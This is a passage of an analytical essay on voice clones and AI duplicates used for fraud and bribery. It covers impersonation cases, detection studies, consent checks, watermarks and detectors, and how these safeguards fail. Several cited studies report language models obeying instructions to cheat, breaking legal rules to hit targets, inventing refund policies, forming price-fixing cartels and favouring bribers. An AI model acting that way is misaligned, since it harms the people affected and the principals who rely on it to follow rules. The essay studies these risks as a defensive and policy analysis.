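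However, the average loss in complaints of business email compromise that mentioned AI was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all complaints of this type. Cloned voices may help thieves ask for more. But companies also investigate large losses more thoroughly, so they are more likely to discover that AI was involved. Only 135 complaints mentioned AI, so a few big thefts could have raised the average.

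Even a perfect count of AI-related fraud would overstate the risk that AI adds, because some of the thieves would have succeeded without it, using a well-written email. A trend over several years might help to separate the effect of AI from fraud that was happening anyway, but the FBI can't provide one yet. Its comparison across years for victims aged 60 and over, who reported $352 million of the AI-related losses, lists the category as not recorded in 2023 or 2024.

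### Four impersonations

Individual cases can show whether a duplicate made a difference to a crime, although they are a poor guide to how common the crime is. The clearest example is the theft from Arup, a British engineering company. In January 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but was convinced by a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to take part. Every other participant was fake. The employee made 15 transfers, totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million), to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

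The written message alone had not worked, so the faked faces and voices probably caused this loss. Hong Kong police said the thieves had prepared the video in advance from public footage and that the figures on screen hardly interacted with the employee, so these fakes were not duplicates in the full sense. This one theft was nearly as large as all the AI-related losses from business email compromise that the FBI recorded in 2025, so a few more like it would raise the totals considerably.

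In February 2025, callers posing as Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, and his staff asked some of the country's richest businesspeople for money to free kidnapped journalists. They promised that the Bank of Italy would repay the money. The callers appear to have used a clone of Crosetto's voice. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which Italian police later traced to a Dutch account and froze. The callers didn't need AI to invent a story that gave their targets a reason to act quickly and keep quiet, but the minister's voice made that story more believable.

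The impersonation of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, seems to have achieved nothing. In June 2025, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under a name that looked like Rubio's government email address. The impostor contacted at least three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, imitating Rubio's writing style and leaving at least two of them voicemails in an AI-generated voice. American officials said the attempts were crude and had failed. No one reported a financial loss, and the State Department thought the aim was to get information or access to accounts. In May, the FBI had warned of similar messages from people posing as senior US officials, and it repeated the warning in December.

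Ferrari stopped a better imitation in July 2024. One of its executives received messages and then a call from someone who sounded like Benedetto Vigna, the chief executive, down to his southern Italian accent. The caller wanted help with a confidential acquisition. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The question worked because the impostor had no way to learn the answer. Dennett's expert readers, judging by content, had often failed to recognise his answers. Ferrari's question would not have worked against a thief who had taken over an authorised duplicate with access to Vigna's messages.

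Two of the four attempts failed, but we can't infer from this how often such attempts succeed, because companies have more reason to publicize a fraud they stopped than one that lost them millions. Arup did not confirm that it was the victim until May 2024, three months after the police had described the case without naming the company.

### Whether people can hear a clone

Arup's employee saw faces, but most people who get a fraudulent call hear only a voice. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners judged a cloned voice to be the same person as the original about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or artificial, they correctly identified the artificial ones about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing.

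The 80% is well above the figure Tang and Groh found, but the recordings in their study were evidently harder to match, even when both were genuine. In both studies, the clones passed often enough to be useful to a thief, who can call somebody else if a clone fails.

Another experiment, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether artificial voices now sound more human than real ones, as some studies have found for artificial faces. Overall they did not, although a few clones sounded more human than the real recordings of the people they copied. Listeners tended to judge clones to be human. The clones were made with cheap tools and small amounts of recorded speech, so the result is more relevant to ordinary fraud than a test of the best available system would be.

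Training doesn't seem to help much either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech, but the listeners became no better at telling it from real speech. The researchers hope that more specialised training could teach people to use the differences their brains already register. Until someone shows that it can, a company would do better to teach its clerks to verify callers by calling them back than to teach them to recognise fake voices.

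None of these experiments reproduces a real fraud, because the listeners expected some fakes, had no money at stake and were mostly unlikely to know the voices well. A grandmother may have heard her grandson speak for twenty years, but if the caller sounds frightened and the line is bad, she has little to compare with her memory of his voice.

### Whether AI is better at winning trust

A copied voice gets a thief through the first few seconds of a conversation, but a person or program then has to continue it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with human operators at romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend or court people online for weeks before steering them into fake investments.

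The researchers told 22 participants that they would exchange messages with two people for a week. One partner was a human operator and the other was a language model set up to text like a person. The participants reported trusting the model more (p = 0.007), and they complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's. The exact rates are uncertain with so few participants, but the result gives little reason to think a scammer would be less effective using a model instead of a human operator.

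Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, most of them trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built up their trust, while the other 13% managed the operation and took the money. The insiders said that language models were already common, for instance for translation, and that operators occasionally used deepfakes when a target insisted on a video call.

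This labour is expensive, so the gangs drop targets who seem to have little money or little interest. If a model holds the conversations instead, people whom the gangs now ignore may become worth pursuing. That would add harm even if each conversation were no more persuasive than before.

Most romance-baiting scams don't copy a real person, since an invented one works as well. Duplicating someone the target knows lets a thief skip the weeks of courtship, because the clerk already trusts the finance director and the grandmother already loves her grandson. But the thief has to find out who trusts whom, and the real person may call the target at any moment. No published trial seems to have compared a convincing duplicate with a human impostor under these conditions, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

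### Fake officials and fake recordings of bribery

There is much less evidence about bribery. The FBI's list of crime types has no entry for it, and a briber and an official who both want the deal are unlikely to report each other. The available evidence differs depending on how a duplicate is involved.

The closest statistics on duplicates of officials that ask for bribes are those for government impersonation. Americans filed 32,424 complaints about it in 2025, with $798 million in losses. Only 260 of those complaints, with $7.1 million in losses, mentioned AI. The statistics don't separate requests for bribes from requests for fines or tax payments, and they probably omit victims who thought they were bribing an official.

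In one well-known example of fabricated evidence of corruption, a recording spread online two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes. Šimečka and the journalist both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. Šimečka's party finished second, but nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, which had many other possible causes.

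### Letting a machine do the dishonest part

The evidence on duplicates that deliver bribe offers is mostly experimental and indirect. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them. In the basic task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported the numbers. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

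About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their die rolls themselves. When they had to write an explicit rule for a machine, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6", about 75% were honest. When they chose examples for the machine to learn from, about 50% were honest. Other participants only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and about 15% chose full accuracy. The results were nearly the same in a second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

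People requested more cheating the less precisely they had to describe it. A finance director who would never write "offer the procurement officer a consultancy" might be willing to tell her duplicate "do what it takes to win this contract". The researchers suggest that vague instructions let people avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. A vague instruction would also give the director a better excuse if someone examined the log.

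Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language, for human assistants as well as for language models. In the die task, requests to cheat were about as common for models as for humans. But across this task and a second one about declaring income for tax, human assistants carried out only roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. A director who sends an employee to hint at a bribe therefore risks a refusal, and using a compliant duplicate instead removes that risk.

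The die-roll results don't establish how often people would use duplicates for bribery. Cheating on a die roll for a few cents is very different from committing a crime that can lead to prison, and there was no procurement officer who might report the offer. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also very old now.

Newer models still break rules, though not always when told to. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 simulated business decisions, such as setting wages or trading shares. The models broke a legal or ethical rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions. Six of the eight did so more often when the user asked for a violation than when they only had a target to meet.

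One test had the opposite result. When users asked the models to exceed a limit on risky investments, none of the eight did. When the models had only a target for returns, two of them exceeded the limit in over 90% of cases. This should worry a company whose finance director gives her duplicate only a goal. However, the benchmark doesn't test bribery, so it is a guess that a duplicate that would exceed an investment limit would also offer a bribe.

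A simulation at Harvard Business School suggests the same. The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung had 20 models run a vending machine business for a simulated year. They told the models to maximise profit and gave them no rules about misconduct. Some models invented company policies to avoid paying refunds, and three formed a cartel to fix prices. If a duplicate can also commit misconduct without being told to, the director's claim that she never asked for a bribe could sometimes be true.

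### AI agents that receive the offer

The official on the other side may also use an AI system, perhaps a duplicate that answers bidders' questions. The success of a bribe could then depend on how that system responds. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models, as assistants to a human auditor. Each model estimated a figure in a company's accounts from a file of evidence. Someone then disputed the estimate without new evidence. In some versions, the client's finance chief added that the company would soon be hiring and that the auditor "would have a good chance if this audit goes well".

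When the client hinted at a job, the models referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 of 742 when the client added an irrelevant remark about moving offices. They were less consistent when the auditor's own boss hinted at a promotion. The three GPT-6 models reported this in 72% of trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Hardly any model lowered its estimate after either kind of hint. Wang points out that professional rules treat a job offer from a client as a threat to an auditor's independence, but leave more to judgement when the hint comes from a superior.

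*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) found a model that was easier to corrupt. The study ran 4,320 games, each with five AI players and 15 rounds. Each round, the players could put points into a shared pool. Each point returned 0.3 to 0.7 points to the player who gave it but 1.5 to 3.5 points to the group, so each player had an incentive to let the others contribute. One player, the leader, could fine those who gave too little. In some versions, players could also send the leader private payments with a note attached.

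Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna chose to give smaller fines to freeloaders who had offered them payments, even when their instructions put the group's earnings first and although accepting a payment did not oblige them to be lenient. Groups running on Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely tried bribery, but their leaders fined players so clumsily that the groups lost much of what they had gained from cooperating. Publishing the offers and fines had mixed effects. When the researchers added a player that always freeloaded and offered the leader a minimal bribe, publication made the group poorer.

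Wang's auditors had professional rules to draw on, and the bribe would have benefited the human they served, while in Baltaji and Varshney's game the payment was added to the leader's own score. The experiments also used different models, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. Neither experiment used duplicates of real people, but in both an AI system received an improper offer. In Baltaji and Varshney's, models also made such offers without a human suggesting it.

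Corruption may depend as much on the institution as on the model. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents played ministries, courts and parliaments in three imaginary systems of government, and a separate model checked the transcripts for corruption. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet played the roles, the checker found serious signs of bribery, theft, favouritism or similar abuses in none of ten runs under one system and six of ten under another. The study doesn't report bribery separately, and ten runs are very few. Some smaller models behaved corruptly in every run under every system, so a city that let such a model deal with bidders could not rely on its procedures alone to prevent corruption.

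## Do safeguards in the product stop misuse?

A developer can act against misuse before anyone makes a duplicate, while the duplicate is talking to people, or after it has produced something harmful. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out most of these safeguards, but a thief who takes over the finance director's authorised duplicate has to work within whatever limits the firm has built.

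### Consent statements

A service can check consent by asking the person whose voice would be cloned to read aloud a sentence the service has just composed. Software then checks that the words are right, that the voice matches the recordings supplied for cloning, and that the speaker is live. Without the voice comparison, the statement would prove only that somebody had agreed. The outsider who took the finance director's voice from a conference talk would fail this check, because he has her recording but can't get her to read the sentence.

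The American organisation Consumer Reports tested six AI voice cloning services and found that four took no basic steps against unauthorised cloning (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, March 2025). According to NBC Miami, those four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only asked customers to tick a box saying they had the speaker's permission. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers easily got round this. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which was much harder to fake. Cloning a voice cost $5 at ElevenLabs and $1 at Resemble AI, and was free at the other four.

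Descript's check shows that a better safeguard was available at the time, in a free product. That could matter in court, because a claimant who calls a design careless normally has to point to a reasonable alternative.

A later test of Speechify suggests that adding a check is not enough. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students at UCLA, reports that Speechify now had a script for the speaker to read, but that this check did not establish consent. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and of a public figure who had not licensed his voice. They also gave the service scripts from known scams, including a grandchild begging for $5,000 bail and a boss asking for gift cards, and its voices read all of them. The complaint is not neutral, since it asks the authorities to act against Speechify, and it covers only one company.

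Strict consent checks can also block honest users. Jennifer Wexton, the congresswoman who spoke through a copy of her earlier voice, might have struggled to read a new sentence in a voice that matched her old recordings. A service needs another way for people like her to prove consent, probably with a human reviewer, and has to keep thieves from exploiting it.

Even a perfect consent check does nothing about a stolen account or a dishonest original.

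### Identity checks and blocked voices

A service can also check who its customer is, for example by comparing an identity document with a live picture. This gives the police a name and makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another email address, but it doesn't show that anyone consented to the cloning. The Consumer Federation of America says Speechify asked only for an email address. Consumer Reports wanted both identity and consent checks "at a bare minimum", according to Senator Maggie Hassan's letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026).

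Identity checks mostly deter people who would be afraid to give their real name. Organised criminals can use stolen identities, and a service that stores thousands of passport copies becomes a target for identity thieves.

Some services refuse to clone well-known voices. Software can turn each uploaded recording into a speaker embedding and compare it with the embeddings of protected people. If the match is close enough, the service rejects the recording. A strict threshold would let through poor recordings of a politician, but loosening it would turn away customers who sound like the politician.

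ElevenLabs told Axios that it blocks the voices of celebrities and public figures (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). Senator Hassan asked the company what percentage of attempts its "no-go voices" policy stops. The percentage matters because a block that fails one time in three would barely slow down someone willing to try a few recordings. Consumer Federation of America testers used Speechify to clone Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the message of a 2024 robocall that told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary.

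These blocks may be more valuable than they look. Investment scams made up most of the losses that the FBI linked to AI, and some used fake endorsements by celebrities and chief executives. A block could also have made it harder to imitate Marco Rubio or Guido Crosetto. It would not help the finance director, because no service would think to put that person on a list. A service could let anybody register their voice for protection, but millions of people would have to hand over the recordings they want to keep away from cloning companies.

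### Consent in OpenAI's Sora

OpenAI tried a more continuous form of consent in the new version of its video app Sora, launched in September 2025. Users could scan their face and record their voice, then choose who could make videos with their likeness. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users could withdraw permission at any time, and could see and delete any video that included them, even other people's drafts. The app blocked videos of public figures who had not used the feature. OpenAI first called these likenesses "cameos" but renamed them "characters" after a company called Cameo won a court challenge, according to iAfrica.

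This is much closer to Danaher and Nyholm's idea of consent to continuing use than a ticked box is. The person who was duplicated could find out about an abuse before it spread, which no consent statement makes possible.

However, the block on public figures did not always work. Users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. On 20 October 2025, he, OpenAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies issued a joint statement on stronger protections, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). A feature that relies on a person's own choices also can't protect someone who is dead. OpenAI temporarily blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made what it called "disrespectful depictions", according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*.

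OpenAI later relaxed the rules for private people. By March 2026, users could make videos from photographs of friends and family after declaring that everyone shown had agreed, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Consumer Reports had criticised this kind of unchecked promise in voice cloning, but OpenAI put stricter limits on these videos than on others and always watermarked them when users shared them.

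The next day OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, as AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports. The app shut on 26 April. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company wanted to move resources to more profitable work, so the closure doesn't show whether the consent system worked. Neither of OpenAI's two posts gives the number of unauthorised likenesses that got through.

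### Disclosure during a conversation

A firm that runs a digital duplicate of a finance director should use software outside the language model to announce that the speaker is an AI, so that nothing said in the conversation can remove the announcement. A new supplier who hears it knows not to treat the duplicate's remarks as statements from the director.

Requiring the duplicate to announce that it is a duplicate won't help the director's colleagues spot an outsider's copy, which won't make the announcement, or a thief who has taken over the authorised duplicate. It would help them more if the duplicate also told them what it is not allowed to do. Once everyone in the company knows that it never discusses payments, they can treat a payment request from it as a warning sign, whoever is giving the instructions.

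### Limits on what the duplicate can do

A rule against payments is much more reliable if the firm enforces it outside the model. The firm can block the duplicate from the payment system, passwords and the contract-signing tool until the director confirms the action on her own phone. The duplicate then can't make a payment without her confirmation, however it interprets its instructions. A written instruction alone is weaker, since language models in business simulations often broke rules to reach a target.

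This stops a thief from using the duplicate to move money directly, but a duplicate with no access to the bank account can still ask a clerk to pay someone. At Arup, the thieves talked an employee into making all 15 transfers. The firm therefore has to control what the duplicate asks for as well. For example, a second program could read each outgoing message and hold anything about payments, bank details or passwords until the director approves it. On a live call, the program would have to check the duplicate's words before it speaks them, and any delay would make the conversation awkward.

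Lin and colleagues built a similar safeguard into their experimental town of personal duplicates. A risk monitor looks for manipulation, romance scams and fraudulent investments, using fixed rules and a language model's reading of the conversation. For instance, if a duplicate recommends high-return investments to a user who seems short of money, the monitor should rate the conversation as high-risk. The system can then warn the user, restrict the duplicate or require extra verification. Their main results concern how well duplicates keep a consistent personality, so it is unclear how many scams the monitor would stop.

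Confirmation also works badly if the director has to give it all day, because she will start tapping "yes" without reading. This is another reason to require it only for payments, credentials and binding promises.

A confirmation step won't stop the director if she wants to bribe the procurement officer, because she will confirm the offer herself. But her confirmation is evidence, and if the duplicate can't promise a consultancy without it, she can't easily claim afterwards that the software made up the promise.

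A hint that well-paid work "will be available" may not count as a promise, so a careful employer would set a rule that covers more than promises for calls with public officials. The duplicate could hold back any mention of jobs, gifts or favours until a compliance officer, not the director, has reviewed it.

### Watermarks and records of origin

If a fraud gets past these safeguards, a watermark might still reveal the fake. One neural network marks the generated speech with a signal that listeners don't notice, and another looks for it. Dennett's plan depended on such watermarks being hard to remove.

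Watermarks now survive ordinary compression well. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, tested two leading systems, AudioSeal and WavMark, set so that about 1% of unmarked recordings would cause a false alarm. Both marks remained detectable in every recording after MP3 or Opus compression. They also survived the loss of all sound above 4 kHz, which is roughly what a traditional telephone line removes.

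AI-based codecs, by contrast, can make watermarks undetectable. These programs compress speech into a very short description, from which a neural network rebuilds the sound. A good codec discards whatever listeners won't miss, and watermarks are designed to go unnoticed. For four of the six AI-based codecs that Juvela tested, the detectors found the marks in at most 2.2% of recordings, hardly more than they would by chance. These codecs also have honest uses, such as sending speech over poor connections, so a mark could disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

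Juvela trained a watermark to withstand two of the codecs. It remained detectable in 63% to 84% of recordings after they were passed through the four codecs that had defeated AudioSeal and WavMark. But a harder attack removed it from nearly four fifths of recordings.

Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, instead put the mark into the codec's internal description of the sound to make the codec more likely to keep it. After repeated processing with that codec, their detector still found the mark in 89% of recordings, compared with 11% for AudioSeal. With a different codec, it found the mark in only 7%, and AudioSeal and WavMark found none. *NeuMark* (2026), which describes a similar system, also reports that the standard watermarks degrade severely.

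Brulec and colleagues also tested whether the detector could read the watermark's short message, which a service might use to identify the customer. After the same repeated processing, the detector recovered the full message from only 25% of recordings. A damaged watermark may therefore show that a recording is synthetic but not who made it.

Watermarks can easily disappear, so a missing one is very weak evidence that content is genuine. They work best against people who don't know or care that the content is marked.

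A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file that lists the tool that made it. OpenAI put these records in all Sora videos, using a standard format called C2PA. The signature makes it hard to change the record unnoticed, but anyone can make a copy of the video without it. Provenance records also don't help the clerk, because a phone call doesn't come with a file. They could be more useful to an official accused of taking a bribe on the basis of a fabricated recording, if journalists come to expect genuine recordings to have them.

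OpenAI also kept internal search tools that could trace a video or its sound back to Sora. These tools don't need the file to carry a mark or a record, but they can only identify what the company's own product made.

### Detectors in the laboratory and on the phone

If there is no watermark, software can look for the small irregularities that speech synthesis leaves. These detectors do very well on standard laboratory recordings but often much worse on the fakes people actually encounter.

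*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested freely available detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, real and fake, that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The average AUC, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than in earlier tests, so most of these detectors did little better than guessing. The best commercial audio detector was right 89% of the time. The collection is harder to classify than everyday material because people mostly submitted items they couldn't judge themselves. But the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the audio, which probably inflates the commercial results.

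The most relevant test of detecting fraudulent calls comes from Microsoft. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) had 80 people make genuine calls to call-centre agents, as well as fraudulent ones using voice-cloning tools of their choice. When set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine speech, the leading detector caught 76% or 88% of the fakes, depending on how the fake voice entered the call.

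Delgado and colleagues attribute much of the gap between how detectors perform in the laboratory and in real life to training data. Most detectors are trained on clean recordings that have never passed through a phone, and adding recordings of real phone transmission improved detection more than using a much larger model did. If they are right, detectors should improve as companies collect better data.

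*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that no training set can cover every combination of voice, synthesiser, microphone and phone line, and that real and synthetic speech will overlap more as synthesis improves. A bigger training set covers more combinations but doesn't reduce the overlap.

Recent tests of detectors for fake speech gave mixed results. In *DetectZoo* (2026), one newer model had an equal error rate of 1.2% on an older collection of speech found online, meaning that it missed 1.2% of fakes at the setting where it also wrongly flagged 1.2% of real recordings. On another collection, the best model's rate was 7.2%. *AUDDT* (2025) reports a detector that did about as well as guessing on a set of celebrity speech. A company considering a detector should therefore test it on its own calls before trusting the advertised accuracy.

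Detectors can wrongly flag genuine speech as fake. One entry in a detection contest, described in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), scored perfectly in three of four categories but wrongly flagged 11.25% of the real recordings in the fourth. The likely cause was a crude rule about file formats, which had worked on the real recordings available to its developers. *AUDDT* warns that detectors may also make this mistake after AI software has cleaned up the sound, as it now does in many calling apps.

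People mistake genuine recordings for fakes even more often than detection software does. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 listeners correctly identified 71.2% of fakes but accepted only 64.1% of genuine recordings as real, down from 72.7% in a smaller 2021 study. Listeners had become more suspicious without getting better at spotting fakes. A detector given the same task was right 94.5% of the time.

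### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a phone company runs a voice-clone detector on every call, and 1 call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice. This rate is invented, since nobody knows the real one. The detector catches 99% of clones and gives a false alarm on 1% of genuine calls. In a million calls, it catches 99 of the 100 clones but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine calls. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are for calls that use a cloned voice.

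In general, if *p* is the share of calls that use a clone, *c* the share of clones the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine calls it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table applies this to three detectors: the one just described, one with the lower of the two catch rates in Microsoft's phone test, and one with the false-alarm rate from the detection contest.

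| Share of calls that use a clone | Catches 99%, 1% false alarms | Catches 76%, 1% false alarms | Catches 99%, 11.25% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 43% | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 89% | 49% |

How far an alarm can be trusted depends mainly on the false-alarm rate and the share of clones among the calls. Missing more clones barely changes it, although it matters to the victims of the missed calls. If the construction company's staff take 200 calls a day, the best of these detectors would give them about two false alarms a day. They would get a cloned call roughly once in 50 working days, and by then they would probably have stopped paying attention to the alarms.

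Detection is much more useful for a small group of risky calls. The company could check only calls that ask for a large payment to a new account. If 1 in 100 of those is fraudulent, half the alarms are right, and ruling out each false alarm takes a few minutes on a call to the real director. A bank could also use a detector's score, together with other signs of fraud, to decide which transfers to delay.

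The company should still call back when the detector finds nothing, because the detector may miss 12% to 24% of clones. This makes it less useful to a company that already verifies every large payment. It helps more where calling back is difficult, or after a theft, when investigators have time to examine a recording with several tools.

### Monitoring, complaints and logs

Cloning services can also monitor what their customers generate. ElevenLabs told Axios that it uses automated and human review to find violations of its rules. Consumer Reports recommends that services automatically flag and block phrases common in scams, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*.

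A phrase filter would have caught the grandchild's plea for bail that Speechify's service produced. It would miss a routine-sounding payment request, so the service also needs to look for patterns in each account's activity. But honest customers vastly outnumber thieves, so automatic bans could hit many honest people, the same problem that alarms on phone calls have. A person should therefore review flagged accounts before the service bans them. The reviewers may have to read confidential text, which a customer like the construction company won't welcome.

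Complaints work best when the fake is public. An official who finds a fabricated recording of himself taking a bribe can ask the platform to remove it and the cloning service to close the account that made it. A grandmother who sent bail money after hearing a cloned voice usually doesn't know which service made the clone, and removing it won't bring the money back. Removing it might protect other families, if the service can connect her complaint to an account.

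The service needs to log who cloned which voice, what evidence of consent they gave and what they generated. For an authorised duplicate, it should also log each instruction, who gave it and from which device. If a company director's duplicate asks for a payment, these records can show that the instruction came from a thief and not the director.

The log proves little about a bribe if the director gave only a vague instruction. For calls with public officials, the firm could require her to write out what the duplicate may offer. This might also deter some people from offering a bribe, since participants in the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues cheated much less when they had to give a machine explicit rules.

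## Can a duplicate be contained once it exists?

Danaher and Nyholm doubt that anyone can meet the mitigation condition, mainly because digital things are hard to confine. They imagine a biological copy of a person, which would be in one place at a time, so somebody could lock it in a cell or, in the extreme case, kill it. A digital duplicate is hard to destroy and easy to copy, share and put to new uses. They compare it to recorded music, which became virtually impossible to protect from piracy once songs were files.

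Containing a duplicate has been described as a control problem. Writers on AI risk usually use that phrase for a superintelligent machine that its makers can't restrain, but people can also lose control of a duplicate that isn't intelligent at all. For example, an employee could copy the duplicate of a firm's finance director onto a memory stick.

The comparison with music fits a voice clone well, because a copy of the clone works as well as the first one, but it fits the director's whole duplicate less well. A stolen copy of the duplicate can't open her mailbox or join her calls unless the thief also has the passwords, and it contains nothing that happened after the theft. While the duplicate runs only on the firm's servers, the firm can switch it off in seconds, which makes it easier to stop than a biological copy would be. Whether anyone can contain a duplicate therefore depends on what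 has got out: the recordings and writings behind it, the finished duplicate, or the general tool that made it.

### What can escape

Recordings are the hardest material to withdraw, and many were public before anyone thought of making a duplicate. Deleting the recording of the director's conference talk would help only if nobody had saved a copy, and a thief needs just a few seconds of it. The director's emails and meeting notes would help a fraudster sound well informed, but they are private, so the firm can still protect them.

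*Unconventional Attack Surfaces*, by the security company TrendAI, explains that a thief's gain from stealing a finished duplicate depends on its design. If the firm fine-tuned a model on the director's emails, a thief who copies its parameters can run it anywhere. Most duplicates of employees instead look up the person's documents before each answer, or consist mainly of instructions and digital keys to office software. A thief can copy the documents, but the firm can cancel the keys. Instead of stealing a document-based duplicate, an attacker may also add a forged note to its files, for example that a supplier has changed banks.

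Some developers publish the general tool, so it can spread beyond their control. Microsoft released the speech generator VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 and removed its code 11 days later, after finding that people had used it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", according to its project page (*VibeVoice*, 2025). The page still links to the parameters of a smaller version, and anyone can download the larger model, with instructions for cloning a voice, from an account that isn't Microsoft's. The larger model's terms forbid impersonation without "explicit, recorded consent", and its listed protections include a spoken disclaimer, a watermark and a log of requests. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can remove the disclaimer and watermark, and has no reason to send anyone a log.

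A year earlier, Microsoft had withheld VALL-E 2, another voice cloner, because it considered the model too dangerous for the public, according to OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024). Withholding a model can keep it out of circulation, but other developers, or another team at the same company, can still publish something similar.

Mistral, a French AI company, published the parameters of the voice cloner it describes in *Voxtral TTS* (2026) but withheld the encoder, which converts a recording into the numbers the model needs to imitate the speaker. Attempts to clone a voice with the public version therefore fail with an error message, quoted in vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*. Customers who want a custom voice have to use Mistral's own platform, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*, and Mistral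 can refuse them there.

This is a sensible precaution, but skilled users may be able to undo it. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), researchers turned a general video and sound generator into a voice cloner by adding one layer and training it for a fairly short time. In tests on 674 combinations of speaker and text, its output was closer to the target voices than that of five dedicated voice cloners, as measured by three speaker-recognition programs. Voxtral is a different kind of model, so the result doesn't prove that someone could restore its missing ability.

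### How good the downloadable tools are

Open-weight speech models are somewhat worse than the best hosted ones. For Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, listeners hear two unlabelled clips of the same text and choose the more natural one. In August 2026, the best open-weight model, Fish Audio S2 Pro, was 20th of 92, with a score of 1,123 against the leader's 1,229. If the scores follow the usual Elo formula, listeners would prefer the open model to the leader in

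1 / (1 + 10^((1229 − 1123)/400)) ≈ 35%

of comparisons, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The larger VibeVoice model was only 76th, so a thief today has better open models to choose from than the one Microsoft tried to take back.

The gap may have changed since August. ElevenLabs released a new hosted model in September, and *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) describes it as first in Artificial Analysis's ranking. Developers' own comparisons deserve some caution. Mistral found that listeners preferred its Voxtral model to ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 in 58.3% of comparisons using stock voices and 68.4% using cloned ones, but Flash v2.5 was slightly ahead in Artificial Analysis's votes on stock voices.

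A cloned voice can also sound natural without sounding like the finance director. In listening tests by the video company HeyGen, reported in *HeyGen Voice* (2026), ElevenLabs' new model beat one from a competitor, Cartesia, on every aspect of quality, but listeners judged Cartesia's clones closer to the original voice in 61.6% of votes. A fraudster may care more about that similarity, which Artificial Analysis's ranking doesn't measure.

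The tools have also become easier to use. *Voicebox clones your voice and gives it to Claude Code* (Botmonster Tech, 2026) describes a free desktop app that clones voices on the user's own computer and offers seven speech engines. The hobbyist site tts-bench compares 99 open speech models and lets visitors filter for those that clone voices. TrendAI reports that after the theft from Arup, the company's chief information officer made a basic deepfake video of himself in about 45 minutes, using only open-source tools.

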